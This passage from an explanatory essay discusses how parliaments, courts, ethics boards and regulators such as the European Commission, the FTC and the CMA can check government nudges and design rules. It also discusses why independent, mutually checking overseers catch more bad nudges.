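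Parliaments can question ministers and demand evidence. In 2011 a House of Lords committee examined the British government's efforts to change people's behaviour, and concluded that nudges were less likely to work on their own. But a government can often introduce a nudge without a vote. *Exploring the behavioural political economy of nudging* cites an executive order by President Obama, which told agencies to use behavioural science, as an example of a president promoting nudges without Congress. Schmidt praises another Obama order that required public participation in making regulations. A later president can revoke such orders.

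Courts can stop an agency that exceeds its powers or skips a required step, as happened with the FTC's "click to cancel" rule, but only if somebody brings a case. Cooper and Kovacic note that US courts don't usually judge whether a policy is wise, and that judicial review of rules doesn't cover an agency's internal enforcement decisions or informal policies.

An independent ethics board could review a ministry's nudge before launch, much as hospital boards review medical research. The board would need the power to delay the nudge, and members whom the ministry couldn't dismiss for objecting.

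Such a board could use the "bill of rights" for nudging that Sunstein and the behavioural economist Lucia Reisch have proposed. Under it, nudges should:

- serve legitimate ends
- respect individual rights
- fit people's own values and interests
- not manipulate people
- generally not take things from people to give to others without explicit consent
- be transparent

The preselected tax refund box probably fails the third test, at least for the 40,000 people who wanted their money. The Tinder profiles are harder to judge. Organ donation is a legitimate aim, but the profiles may have fooled users for a few seconds, and honest reviewers could disagree about whether that is manipulation. The list is only a proposal, and it would create rights only if people could enforce it.

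### When one body writes the rules and imposes the fines

The European Commission drafted the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which would also let it extend the law's blacklist, investigate firms and fine them. At present it coordinates large consumer cases but can't enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). Combining these powers has an advantage, because investigators are often the first to see new tricks. But it also risks confirmation bias, because officials who have just blacklisted a design have a reason to find that it harms people.

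The European Parliament and the Council can keep the power to block additions to the blacklist. Firms can challenge fines in court. Cooper and Kovacic suggest that agencies also have an internal "B-Team" of staff who argue the firm's side before a case goes ahead. At the FTC, economists and the lawyers handling the case make separate recommendations. The CMA's hearings provide less separation, since one of the three decision-makers may have led the investigation.

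These checks mainly protect firms from too much enforcement. A fined company has lawyers and a strong reason to appeal. If the Commission ignores a harmful design, users can complain and consumer groups can campaign, but they will find it much harder to get a court to intervene. The checks are therefore weakest against too little enforcement, which is the more likely failure of an authority under the industry's influence.

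### Does the last overseer need an overseer?

Cooper and Kovacic consider whether legislatures or courts could protect regulators from their own biases by removing bad options. Someone would have to know which options were bad, and legislators and judges have biases too, so there is no unbiased choice architect to oversee the others.

Oversight doesn't need an unbiased overseer if parliaments, regulators, courts, journalists and voters can check each other. All of them are biased, but in different ways. For example, a regulator who wants headlines may exaggerate the harm from a design, and the firm's lawyers will play it down, but a judge hears both sides.

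Multiple checks on a government work better when they are independent. Suppose a parliamentary committee, an auditor and a newspaper each catch 40 percent of a government's bad nudges. Together they catch about 78 percent if they work independently, but only 40 percent if they all rely on the same government report.

Mutual checks also fail when one party controls several of the institutions, when each assumes that another has already looked, or when software changes a screen faster than anyone can review the changes. The tax refund box could escape every check. Parliament never voted on it, no taxpayer has a reason to go to court, and the tax authority might state in its annual report only that most people chose to leave their refund for next year. To find the 40,000 who didn't want this, an auditor would have to test the page with nothing preselected.
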